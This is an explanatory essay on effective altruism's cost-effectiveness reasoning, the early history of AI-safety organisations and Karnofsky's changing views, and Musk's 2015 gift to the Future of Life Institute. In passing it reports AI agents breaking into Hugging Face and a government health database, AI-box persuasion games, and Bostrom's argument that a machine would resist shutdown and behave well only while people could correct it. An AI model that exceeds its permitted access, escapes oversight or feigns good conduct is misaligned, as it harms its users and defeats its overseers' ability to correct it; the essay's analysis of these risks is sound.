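# Effective Altruism, AI Safety and Elon Musk

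## What effective altruism is and why its reasoning leads to AI

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that took its name in 2011 and uses evidence and calculation to decide how money and careers can do the most good. Its members donate to malaria charities, campaign against factory farming, and work on dangers to humanity as a whole, including engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence. Outsiders have long known it for insecticide-treated bed nets, which cost about $6 each and keep malarial mosquitoes off sleeping children.

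Malaria nets still attract very large gifts. On August 24, 2026, Coefficient Giving (2026) announced the largest grant in its history, for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It contributed $212 million, and the charity evaluator GiveWell added $64 million. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, mainly gives away the money of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Three weeks later, the US Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, traces the quarrel to the movement's role in helping to shape and fund work on AI safety, which has set some of its supporters against the Trump administration's push for faster AI development.

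What connects the nets to the AI is an argument, and it starts from commitments that have nothing in particular to do with technology.

### Impartiality, evidence and the comparison of causes

According to Levov's *Getting Good* (2026), most effective altruists trace their ideas to "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", a 1972 essay by the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. Singer asked readers to imagine walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. They ought to wade in, he argued, because muddy clothes matter little compared with a death. He applied the same principle to a famine in Bangladesh, arguing that people ought to prevent something very bad if they can do so without giving up anything morally significant, however far away it is. The movement took from this a rule of impartiality, which says that everyone's wellbeing counts equally wherever they live. Many members count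 animals too. Plenty of people resist the rule. When Levov first heard the parable in a talk, the author wondered why anyone should send money to a stranger on the other side of the world.

Effective altruism, at least as its founders describe it, requires less of people than Singer does in his essay. They call it a project, like science. Its aim is to find out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, and then to do it. Someone can take part by giving a tenth of their income and keep the rest without contradiction.

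The commitment to evidence shows in the research behind the Congo grant, which GiveWell describes in *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC*. Congolese provinces hold their net campaigns at different times, so GiveWell's researchers could compare households that lived near each other on opposite sides of a provincial border, where one side had new nets and the other did not. They used a household survey from 2023–2024, in which women recounted the births and survival of their children, and worked out how long ago each household's province had last held a campaign. They found that campaigns reduced both malaria infections and child deaths. GiveWell's working estimate, based on an earlier review of studies from several countries, is that a year of effective protection lowers a child's risk of dying from malaria by 24% to 56%, depending on the place. An outside researcher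 has repeated the Congo analysis, and GiveWell is still reviewing the results.

Even estimates built this way are rough. In GiveWell's 2026 webinar *Looking Back to Give Better*, the organisation's Alex Cohen called them "pretty noisy" after one programme turned out to do about twice as much good per dollar as GiveWell had expected.

Most charities pick a problem and then look for a good way to attack it. Effective altruists also compare the problems themselves, a practice they call cause prioritisation. They ask about a problem's scale, about how much extra work would help (its tractability) and about its neglectedness. Multiplied together, these give the good that one extra dollar does:

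*good per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)*

The percentages cancel, leaving good per dollar. The last factor, neglectedness, strongly favours small fields, because a dollar added to a field that spends $1 million a year is a thousand times larger, as a share of the total, than a dollar added to one that spends $1 billion. Researchers can estimate all the factors for nets from data, but for many other problems they have to guess.

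*Timeline of effective altruism* dates an early attack on the movement to November 2013, when Ken Berger and Robert Penna of Charity Navigator, which rates American charities, published "The Elitist Philanthropy of So-Called Effective Altruism". They objected to weighing causes and beneficiaries against one another. The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, replied that such comparisons are hard but often unavoidable, and that giving to an art gallery is the worse kind of elitism.

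### The first institutions

Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell in 2007, before the movement had its name. They left their jobs, raised $300,000 from former coworkers and set out to find charities that could show results. In November 2009 the Oxford philosophers MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can (GWWC) with Ord's wife, Bernadette Young. Its members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Sixty-four people joined within a year, and the number has since passed 10,000. *GWWC's 2026 strategy* (2026) puts their recorded giving at $500 million.

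80,000 Hours, a career advice organization named after the rough number of hours in a working life, began quietly in February 2011. According to MacAskill (2014), in *The history of the term 'effective altruism'*, it shifted attention in Oxford from charity alone to a person's whole life. This probably helped AI safety later, because a field with hardly any charities or researchers needs people first, whereas a donor can buy bed nets through an existing charity.

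The two Oxford groups wanted to hire staff and needed a shared legal entity. They also had no good word for people like themselves, and usually said "super-hardcore do-gooder" as a joke. On December 5, 2011 they voted on a shortlist of names that included the Rational Altruist Community, the Alliance for Rational Compassion and the Big Visions Network. The Centre for Effective Altruism won by a clear margin. The founders intended the Centre to have no public presence, and MacAskill thought the phrase "effective altruism" was too abstract to catch on. Readers of his account have since found earlier uses of the phrase, including a wiki page from January 2003 and a single use in 2007 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky doubted that this one use amounted to coining the term.

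### From charity to AI

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, above all through loss of human control. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, so a permanent worldwide tyranny would count even if most people survived it. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. These ideas overlap, but someone can work on AI safety and reject longtermism, or be a longtermist and worry mostly about pandemics.

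The argument that runs from charity to AI has five premises:

1. Future people count.
2. Extinction would remove them.
3. AI may cause extinction.
4. Few people work on preventing it.
5. Money can lower the risk.

Singer's pond argument seems to extend easily to future people. If the worth of a life doesn't depend on where someone lives, it shouldn't depend on when they live either. Almost everyone would agree that a company that carelessly buries poison wrongs the people who drink it 300 years later. Extinction is a harder case because the future people would never exist, and some philosophers hold that failing to create a person wrongs nobody. On their view, extinction is terrible for the people it kills, but the absence of later generations adds little or nothing to how bad it is. How much is at stake in preventing extinction depends on whether they are right, which no survey or trial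 can settle.

For those who count the missing generations, extinction differs from other disasters because it also removes everyone who would have come after. A plague that kills 99% of humanity, by contrast, leaves survivors who may rebuild. *History of effective altruism* names the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" as an influential source for this line of thought. The paper argued that delays in technology could deprive humanity of many billions of happy lives in space. But Bostrom concluded that safety should come before speed, since extinction loses the whole future while a delay loses only a small part of it.

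The worry about AI is that developers may build systems more capable than people before knowing how to give them the intended goals, and that such a system could resist correction. Singer, answering the government in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026), points to recent cases where OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face and an Australian government health database. These cases are good evidence that capable systems can act against people's wishes, but much weaker evidence about extinction, which would require a system that nobody could stop.

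The early case for working on AI safety relied heavily on its neglectedness. Some members of the movement took it up years before the release of ChatGPT in 2022, while the field was still tiny and one more researcher or grant made a visible difference. This argument weakens as the field grows. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, report that many followers of the movement have gravitated to the leading AI companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

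The least certain part of this reasoning is whether money lowers the risk. GiveWell can compare provinces that received new mosquito nets with provinces that did not, but there is no second world without the grant to compare when a donor funds AI safety. A grant might even speed up the technology the donor hoped to make safer.

### An illustrative calculation

A donor who accepts all five premises still has to ask whether funding AI safety would do more good than funding bed nets. Effective altruists usually answer with expected value, the size of a benefit multiplied by its probability. For example, a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people has an expected value of 10 lives. The numbers here are illustrative, because nobody has measured how much $1 million changes the risk from AI.

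Suppose bed nets save one life for every $5,000. Then $1 million of nets saves 200 people. About 8 billion people are alive today, so if only they count, $1 million spent on AI safety would save as many lives on average if it cut the probability of extinction by 200 in 8 billion, or 1 in 40 million.

The current price is slightly higher. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (last updated September 2025) gives an average of $5,500 per life saved for the nets it funded in 2022–2024, and a range of $3,500 to $5,500 across its four recommended programmes. The Congo grant looks cheaper than that average. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) estimates that the $276 million grant will avert about 67,000 deaths, or roughly $4,100 per death averted. This simple division leaves out what other funders pay.

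| Cost per life saved | Lives saved by $1 million | Matching cut in extinction risk, counting 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 (round figure) | 200 | 1 in 40 million |
| $5,500 (GiveWell's average for nets) | 182 | 1 in 44 million |
| $4,100 (Congo grant, by division) | 243 | 1 in 33 million |
| $3,500 (vitamin A supplements) | 286 | 1 in 28 million |

So the comparison depends heavily on how many people count and hardly at all on the cost of saving a life. Suppose 100 trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives. At roughly today's 130 million births a year, that would take about 770,000 years, which is not long for a mammal species. A gift that cuts the risk of extinction by 1 in a billion would then save 100,000 expected lives, about 550 times as many as the same money would save through nets at $5,500 per life. If only people alive today count, the gift would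 save 8 expected lives, and nets would save more than twenty times as many.

### Tiny probabilities

The main objection is that the 1 in a billion figure is made up, and the result depends on it. If the figure were 1 in a trillion, the gift would save 100 expected lives, fewer than the nets save. A donor has no available evidence that could show which figure is closer to the truth. The gift also might not help at all. If it raised the risk by 1 in a billion, the result would be a loss of 100,000 expected lives.

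Philosophers call the general problem Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises a benefit so vast that the expected value favours handing it over, even if there is only a minute chance that the stranger is honest. Nearly everyone would refuse, and a donor who hears about trillions of future people may feel entitled to refuse as well. Some members of the movement had early doubts about such reasoning. In the summer of 2013, one of them, Peter Hurford, published three posts explaining his scepticism about work on existential risk and the far future.

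Another objection is to the 100 trillion figure. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad challenges people who believe both that existential risk is high and that reducing it has astronomical value. If humanity has a 10% chance of dying out in this and every future century, it can expect to survive about nine centuries, counting this one. Eliminating this century's risk entirely raises that to ten. The gain is only one century because the danger returns in the next, and the same holds for any other constant level of risk. Reducing risk now has astronomical value only if this century is unusually dangerous and later ones are far safer. Some longtermists believe that, but it needs a separate argument.

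Many advocates of AI safety reply that their case does not depend on trillions of future people, because they do not think the risk is tiny. Nolan and Forlini describe effective altruists who believe that AI has "a good chance of destroying humanity" unless researchers find ways to keep it obedient to human instructions and values. For anyone who believes this, protecting the people now alive is reason enough to act. If the chance of extinction is 10%, the expected toll among the living is 800 million, and $1 billion spent on safety would save as many expected lives as $1 billion spent on nets if it removed about one part in 4,400 of the danger. If the chance is one in a million, removing the danger completely would save 8,000 expected lives, as many as $44 million spent on nets. People can also support this work without expecting disaster. Singer rejects the label "doomer", a mostly hostile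 word for someone who thinks AI is likely to destroy humanity, and believes that AI can go well, but he still defends the people who work on its risks.

This is a fair answer to the charge that advocates multiply a negligible risk by an enormous future, but it is weaker evidence that donations reduce the risk. Someone may put the danger at one in ten and still have no idea whether a particular $1 million lowers it by 1 in 44 million, by far more, or not at all. Some large risks are large because nobody knows how to reduce them. Donors here have to trust a judgement about researchers and their plans, and they have nothing like a household survey to check it against.

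Concern about AI extends beyond the movement's own institutions. Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, has warned about AI and paid for research on its safety, but he has not founded or led any of those institutions. People disagree about whether he counts as an effective altruist.

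## How concern about AI entered the movement, 2000–2014

Concern about AI is older than effective altruism. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good predicted that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* lists many more warnings from before 2000, by scientists and in novels and films, but the first organisations devoted to the problem were founded later.

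### The Singularity Institute, Oxford and LessWrong

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on July 27, 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who funded it. The founders wanted to speed up the development of AI, but Yudkowsky came to worry that machines smarter than humans might harm people, and from 2005 the institute's staff concentrated on that danger. Yudkowsky called an AI "Friendly" if its goals fit with human values, and until 2006 the institute's official mission was to create one. In January 2013, after selling its old name, the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

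In an unusual series of early experiments, Yudkowsky played an AI locked in a box and tried to talk another person into letting it out. He succeeded in the first three, in 2002 and 2005. These were games with volunteers, so they provide little evidence about real machines. The third opponent, Carl Shulman, later impressed GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky.

Nick Bostrom came to the subject from philosophy. In 2003 he published "Astronomical Waste", on the value of the far future, and "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which introduced the paperclip maximiser. This imaginary machine is told to make paperclips and, without malice, keeps going until it has used up everything within reach, including people. In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group devoted to existential risk. According to Fortune (2020), its donors included Musk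 and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype.

LessWrong, which opened in 2009, grew out of *Overcoming Bias*, a blog the economist Robin Hanson started in November 2006. Yudkowsky wrote a long series of posts for the blog on why people reason badly and how they could do better, and these became LessWrong's founding material. The people around the site, usually called the rationalist community, were discussing AI risk before anyone called themselves an effective altruist.

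### How the groups came together

In Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism, and people moved between research on existential risk and the movement's organisations. Nick Beckstead, for example, worked at the institute before joining Open Philanthropy, where he led grantmaking to help the movement grow.

In the San Francisco Bay Area, the groups shared readers and donors. Karnofsky had met Shulman and others in this circle in 2007. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* (2016), he calls them "pre-effective-altruists". Altruism did not yet seem to him their main interest, and most of the writing he associated with them was about rationality. That began to change in mid-2010, when LessWrong published an article in favour of giving generously and effectively. A few months later, the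 site held a contest for the best article on efficient charity. Karnofsky was also getting more and more questions about whether to donate to the Singularity Institute.

Early donors also connected the groups. PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel helped fund the Singularity Summit, a conference the institute ran from 2006. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* still lists the Thiel Foundation among the organisation's largest donors, though Thiel appears to have stopped giving in this area after 2015.

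Tallinn came to the institute through Yudkowsky's essays. After finishing them, he emailed Yudkowsky to offer help, and soon afterwards the two talked for four hours at a Panera Bread in Millbrae, California. Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* puts Tallinn's first cheque at $5,000. MIRI's *Top Contributors* now credits him with $1,631,447, including matching funds. He co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University in 2012 and the Future of Life Institute in Massachusetts in 2014.

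Tallinn argued for the cause as well as funding it. In a 2011 exchange with Karnofsky (GiveWell, 2011), he suggested research on "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if it began to behave unexpectedly. Karnofsky doubted that anyone could do useful work so early, and told Tallinn that some of the institute's research was a bit like designing Facebook before the internet was in use.

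### Karnofsky's critique of 2012

In June 2010, Karnofsky wrote on GiveWell's blog that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the discussion (GiveWell, 2010). But he did not think the institute was a good place to donate. When he interviewed its staff in February 2011, they told him about plans for a panel of experts to make sense of research on topics such as nutrition, according to his notes (Karnofsky, 2011).

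On May 11, 2012, Karnofsky set out his reasons at length on LessWrong, where the institute's supporters would read them. *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) criticised both the argument and the organisation. Those who commented on a draft included Cari Tuna, who would become one of the main funders of AI safety, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic.

The institute's supporters expected that someone would eventually build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine far more intelligent than people in every way that matters. They thought it would pursue some goal with overwhelming power and destroy humanity unless its builders had made it Friendly. They therefore believed that somebody had to work out a theory of Friendliness before anyone built an AGI.

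Karnofsky thought such a theory would probably fail. He imagined that a team had a formal proof that its machine was safe, and that a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the proof. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90% if the team then switched the machine on. The proof might contain a mistake, or its definition of safety might be wrong, as often happens in cryptography even after decades of practice. By the institute's own reasoning, one small error could be fatal. Complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way, and this plan allowed no tests.

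Karnofsky preferred a different kind of machine, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, scores many routes and displays the best, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would do the same calculation and then drive the car. Karnofsky argued that nearly all existing software could run as a tool and that an AGI probably could too. He argued that such a machine would have no reason to deceive its user and could help people work out how to build a safe agent. Yet the institute's writers seemed to assume that an AGI would be an agent. He concluded that their work, if it affected the risk at all, would increase it.

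Karnofsky also found the scenario too specific, because it depended on a sudden jump from ordinary software to AGI. He thought specialised programs might instead improve step by step and change the world so much that any theory written in 2012 became useless. He put the chance at over 90% that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant. He had smaller doubts, such as whether a hostile AGI would bother to attack. He pointed out that humans would like to be rid of mosquitoes in many places but have not managed it, and might strike a deal with them if they could. If these smaller doubts had been his only ones, he would have thought the case strong enough to invest in.

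Some supporters argued that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation. Karnofsky rejected this argument as a case of Pascal's mugging and noted that the institute's leading figures rejected it too. He suggested that donors who cared about existential risk should put their money in a fund and wait for better organisations. He thought the cause itself was promising and planned to investigate it further.

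### The institute's replies

Karnofsky offered to read up to 50,000 words of official replies. The institute's staff sent him just under 14,000, mostly by Yudkowsky and by Luke Muehlhauser, who had recently become executive director. Muehlhauser conceded much of what Karnofsky had written about the organisation. When he took the job, he phoned the institute's advisers, and most of them told him nobody there had asked for their advice before.

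| Karnofsky's criticism | Muehlhauser's reply |
|---|---|
| The institute had few impressive endorsements, and even Thiel seemed to disagree with its views | Staff had not tried hard to get endorsements and were now starting to |
| Staff passed up chances to test their abilities, for example by developing commercial products | Quick tests are worth having, but most products would distract from the mission |
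| Staff believed without good evidence that they were unusually rational | They probably were more rational than most people, but had often overestimated it |
| Most of their time went on things other than AI theory | A research team needed millions of dollars a year and rare recruits, so they had built a community first |
| Someone stole $118,803 in 2009, when the year's budget was $541,080 | Two former employees took it; the institute had won judgments against both and tightened its controls |

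Muehlhauser conceded less in his replies on AI itself. He agreed that building a Friendly AI would be extremely hard, but thought that not trying would be worse. He denied that his case depended on a sudden jump in AI capabilities. He argued that machines will eventually do most tasks and will not necessarily do what people want, so it makes sense to start training experts now.

Yudkowsky disputed the idea that an AI would be much safer as a tool that only gives advice. Suppose a machine gives its users a DNA sequence and tells them that the resulting protein will cure cancer. The users cannot check this, so they have to trust it, and a machine whose advice people follow blindly is not much safer than one that acts. If the machine must produce plans that people can understand, its programmers have to define a good explanation mathematically, and a poor definition may favour explanations that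 are merely persuasive. Yudkowsky also disputed that software usually waits for permission. A car adjusts its fuel mix without the driver's approval, and trading programs buy and sell shares far faster than anyone could approve each order.

Muehlhauser added that if six careful teams built only tools, a seventh could still build an agent, because agents are more useful. Karnofsky had partly anticipated this, arguing that a programmer reckless enough to release an AGI as an agent would ignore Friendliness theory too, so the remedy was better security. Companies did go on to build agents, including the OpenAI systems that broke into Hugging Face, so Muehlhauser was right about the incentives, but this does not show that the institute's theory would have helped.

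Karnofsky also replied that Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser had described a broader mission than the one he had attacked. This broader mission was to gather experts on the whole problem of AI risk. It met some of his objections, but he thought an organisation with such a broad mission should have to show more impressive results.

### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

The two sides kept talking. Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that Karnofsky met MIRI's leaders in October 2013 to discuss their strategy, and brought two advisers, Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt. They also met at the movement's events. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (2014), Yudkowsky said that most of what he knew about Karnofsky's views on existential risk came from the 2013 Effective Altruism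 Summit. Karnofsky told him that he preferred to think about global catastrophic risks, a wider class that includes disasters people would survive.

The central argument of Bostrom's *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014) starts from the possibility that machines will surpass people at nearly every intellectual task, including designing better machines. Progress could then become very fast, since each improvement would help with the next. Greater intelligence would not guarantee good values, because a machine could pursue almost any goal skilfully, whether curing disease or making paperclips. Whatever its goal, a machine would usually have reason to gather resources and resist being switched off, since both would help it reach that goal. A machine that understood its position might also behave well only while people could still correct it. Bostrom concluded that people must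 solve the problem of control before they build such a machine, as they may not get a second chance.

Yudkowsky and his colleagues had been making much the same case as Bostrom's book for years, though Karnofsky thought they had made it less clearly and carefully. When Karnofsky skimmed the book before its release, he expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead, public figures praised it, and Bostrom's views influenced Musk, among others. Stuart Russell, a mainstream AI researcher, agreed that giving machines the right values was a real problem.

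### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

On September 6, 2016, Karnofsky (2016) wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he had changed his views on AI risk, the effective altruism community and what makes an idea promising. The biggest change concerned experts. In 2012 he had assumed that every important topic has people who understand it deeply, and that if computer scientists ignored the Singularity Institute, they must have good reasons. He had guessed that one of those reasons was the difference between tools and agents.

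He began to doubt this after moving to San Francisco in 2013 and getting to know people who worked on AI. Most of their colleagues took no interest in the question or avoided it for fear of looking unserious, and they did not seem to have a particular rebuttal. By June 2014 he suspected that people were neglecting something worth doing. The reaction to *Superintelligence* then surprised him greatly. Many of its points were new to researchers, the criticisms he read were weak, and none of the researchers he came across used his argument about tools. A conference on AI risk in early 2015 convinced him that there were no experts whose silence could count as evidence, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the risks than Bostrom and MIRI's staff.

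Researchers were also making rapid progress with deep learning and reinforcement learning, and both counted against his old position. He had expected people to be able to inspect a tool's reasoning, but a deep learning program learns from examples, and its makers often cannot tell how it reaches its answers. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by acting and receiving rewards, and he now thought that agents might be easier to build than tools.

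Karnofsky had also distrusted projects that lacked regular feedback from the world, but he softened on this too. He found from reading history that Bell Labs and similar institutions had produced great value through long, risky investments with little competition. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham had used reasoning to reach positions that looked strange at the time but good later, such as the decriminalisation of homosexuality. MIRI had also become better run. In the Open Philanthropy document, Karnofsky also considers whether his social life had swayed him. He shared a house with Beckstead, and he thought his changing circle had played a relatively minor part.

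For a while Karnofsky worried that the book and Musk's $10 million gift to the Future of Life Institute in 2015 might already have drawn enough money and attention to the field. After another year of investigation, he decided that they had not. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity* (2016), he made the cause a major priority at Open Philanthropy and judged it extremely important, highly neglected and reasonably tractable. The main concern was "transformative AI", which he defined in *Some Background on Open Philanthropy's Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) roughly as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

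Most of this evidence was about people. Karnofsky had found that AI researchers had no strong counterargument, which removed his main reason for dismissing the danger but gave little direct support for believing in it. Researchers who have hardly considered a question will not have good answers to it, whatever the truth is. He admitted that the case was far from settled and did not think it unreasonable for others to keep his earlier view.

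### Did the movement find AI, or did AI find the movement?

On one reading of this history, effective altruists came to AI through their own reasoning, and Karnofsky is the best evidence for this. He ran a charity evaluator, knew the argument about AI for nine years before acting on it, and published the most thorough criticism of the people who made it. He then applied the same three criteria that Open Philanthropy used for its other causes. His change of mind also had large practical effects. Open Philanthropy has given MIRI $15.9 million, nearly ten times as much as Tallinn has.

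On the other reading, people who already worried about AI joined the movement. The dates support this. The Singularity Institute was eleven years old when the Centre for Effective Altruism got its name, and LessWrong's members were writing about AI before they wrote much about charity. When Karnofsky credits "the effective altruism community" with spotting the danger of AI early, he means the people he first met in 2007, and he expressly excludes Peter Singer and the people he knew as GiveWell donors. He is therefore largely crediting the rationalist community under a newer name.

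The second reading better explains where the concern came from, though the first better explains why the largest donors came to share it. Shulman, Tallinn and others had been putting the argument to Karnofsky for years, so even he did not work it out alone. Effective altruists might still have become concerned about AI without them. The American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner discussed the dangers of AGI in a 2004 book, apparently without drawing on Yudkowsky or Bostrom. But Posner did not start an institute or a website, and without people who had done both, the movement would probably have taken up the concern several years later.

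## Musk's $10 million gift and the conferences of 2015

On August 3, 2014, Musk tweeted that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was worth reading and that AI was potentially "more dangerous than nukes". Thousands of people shared or liked the post, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk*. Pasick (2014), in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, quotes a second post from the same day, in which Musk hoped that people were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. In October, Musk compared work on AI to "summoning the demon".

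Musk had already invested in Vicarious, a San Francisco company that was trying to match human intelligence in vision, language and movement, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk*.

It is unclear who first interested Musk in the danger of AI. Bostrom's book evidently impressed him, but he also had ties to the organisations that worried about AI. CSER (2015), the Cambridge centre for research on existential risk, described him as one of its advisers when it welcomed his gift, and he sat on the scientific advisory board of the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Tallinn had co-founded both organisations, so he is a likely link.

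### The Puerto Rico conference and the open letter

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded FLI in March 2014 with Tallinn, Viktoriya Krakovna, Anthony Aguirre and Meia Chita-Tegmark, according to Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute*. Volunteers did all the work. The advisory board included scientists, such as Stephen Hawking and Stuart Russell, and the actors Alan Alda and Morgan Freeman.

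FLI held its first conference in Puerto Rico on the first weekend of 2015. This was the meeting that convinced Karnofsky that AI researchers had no hidden rebuttal to the worry about AI. Musk attended too. Tegmark and his colleagues passed round an open letter there and published it on January 12. Its signers declared that AI could bring enormous benefits, perhaps even an end to disease and poverty, and called for research on how to avoid the pitfalls. A twelve-page list of research topics came with the letter and divided the technical work into four problems:

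- **Verification:** proving that a system meets its specification
- **Validity:** making sure that a system which meets its specification does nothing unwanted
- **Security:** stopping outsiders from tampering with it
- **Control:** keeping people able to correct it once it is running

A delivery robot that follows its programmed route perfectly, for example, would pass on verification but fail on validity if the route ran through a playground. Much of the list concerned similarly ordinary problems, including self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and lost jobs. Superintelligence came up mainly towards the end.

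More than 150 people signed the letter at first, including the three founders of DeepMind and the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. HuffPost's *Future of AI at SciFoo 2015* later put the number above 6,000. Tegmark had wanted the letter to unite people who feared superintelligence with people like the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who thought one-sided media coverage was giving AI a bad name. The letter's breadth attracted signatures but made them hard to interpret.

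Karnofsky's staff could not tell how many signers thought that losing control of advanced AI was a problem worth researching. They reasoned that if the signers did think so, the danger should be taken more seriously, and that if they had signed without thinking about it, that was also concerning, because the people best placed to examine the question were not doing so. This reasoning is a little too convenient, since both readings lead to the same conclusion.

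Three days after the letter came out, FLI announced that Musk would give $10 million for a research programme to keep AI beneficial. He presented the gift as a response to the signatures. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said, adding that he agreed with them. Reporters treated the gift more playfully. A typical headline was socalTECH's *SpaceX's Elon Musk Puts Up $10M To Fend Off Killer Robot Armies* (2015), and The Christian Science Monitor ran a similar one, *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising*.

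### The 37 grants

FLI set aside $6 million of Musk's money for an open competition. Applicants had until March 1 to send in a first proposal of 300 to 1,000 words. On February 6, Daniel Dewey, a researcher at Bostrom's institute who was helping run the competition, posted the call on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, and encouraged its members to apply. FLI received about 300 applications, which together asked for nearly $100 million.

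On July 1, 2015, FLI named 37 winning teams and said it planned to give them about $7 million over up to three years. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) lists several of them, and Open Philanthropy described others.

| Recipient | Subject |
|---|---|
| Stuart Russell (Berkeley), Owain Evans and Paul Christiano, in separate projects | How a machine could learn what people value |
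| Benja Fallenstein (MIRI) | Keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values |
| Manuela Veloso (Carnegie Mellon) | Getting AI systems to explain their decisions |
| Thomas Dietterich (Oregon State) | Getting a system to notice when it faces something new |
| Stefano Ermon (Stanford) | Getting a system to judge how confident it should be |
| Michael Webb (Stanford) | The economic effects of AI |
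| Heather Roff | Human control of autonomous weapons ($136,000) |
| Oxford and Cambridge universities | A joint centre for AI policy ($1.5 million) |

Some of these projects tackled the problem in Bostrom's book directly. Programmers struggle to write down everything people care about, so a machine might instead work out people's aims by watching what they do. Other projects would have been useful even if superintelligence never arrived. *Why Elon Musk is donating millions to make artificial intelligence safer* (Vanian, 2015) illustrates Veloso's kind of research with a trading program that makes excellent profits partly by breaking the law. If its owners could ask the program why it made each trade, they could stop it.

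Dietterich, who was president of the main association of AI researchers, described his grant as a break with tradition. Early AI programs played chess, where the programmer knows every rule, and later ones used probabilities to handle kinds of uncertainty their designers had listed in advance. He wanted a system that would behave cautiously when it met something its designers had never thought of.

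The largest grant went to people who already worked on existential risk. Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) valued it at £1 million and predicted that it would make Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute the world's largest institute working on smarter-than-human AI.

### Where Musk's money met the movement's

Open Philanthropy, then still part of GiveWell, gave $1,186,000 of the $7 million that Vanian credited entirely to Musk. That leaves about $5.8 million from Musk. FLI kept the other $4 million of his gift for later work.

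GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains why Open Philanthropy joined in. Its staff believed that this was the first competition to fund mainstream academic research on AI safety, and they wanted it to go well. If good researchers wrote proposals and got no funding, they might not come back to the subject. With $6 million, FLI would have had to turn down a number of promising projects.

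Musk's conditions caused another difficulty. He had required FLI to spend the money evenly, at $2 million a year for three years, while most applicants wanted the same amount in every year of their project. If FLI had given half of the first year's $2 million to one-year projects, $1 million would have gone unspent in each of the next two years, and FLI would have used only $4 million of the $6 million. Open Philanthropy put no such condition on its money, so it could pay for the shorter projects. Its staff also persuaded many applicants to spread their budgets over a longer period.

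The grant also gave Open Philanthropy influence over which projects were funded. Dario Amodei, then one of its technical advisers, joined the review panel and argued for 11 proposals to advance to the second round. Ten did, and four of those won grants. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) estimates that about eight of the 37 projects had been below the cut-off before Open Philanthropy offered to contribute.

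Open Philanthropy felt that FLI, which was both its partner and an organisation asking it for money, had overstated the number of very strong first-round proposals. FLI had also advised finalists to ask for less than $100,000, which made applying less worthwhile. Some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds, and Open Philanthropy suspected that this was one reason the winners included little work on deep learning. In hindsight this was a serious gap, because today's most capable AI systems are built with deep learning.

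The staff also published a long list of personal connections. Dewey was a friend and former colleague of Nick Beckstead, who took part in the decision to make the grant. Beckstead was a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which was behind two of the proposals. MIRI was behind two more. Its former director, Luke Muehlhauser, now worked for GiveWell, and its current director, Nate Soares, shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. The disclosure was unusually open, and it shows how small the field was. Many of the advisers, administrators and applicants in the competition Musk funded already knew one another through effective altruism.

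### EA Global at Google

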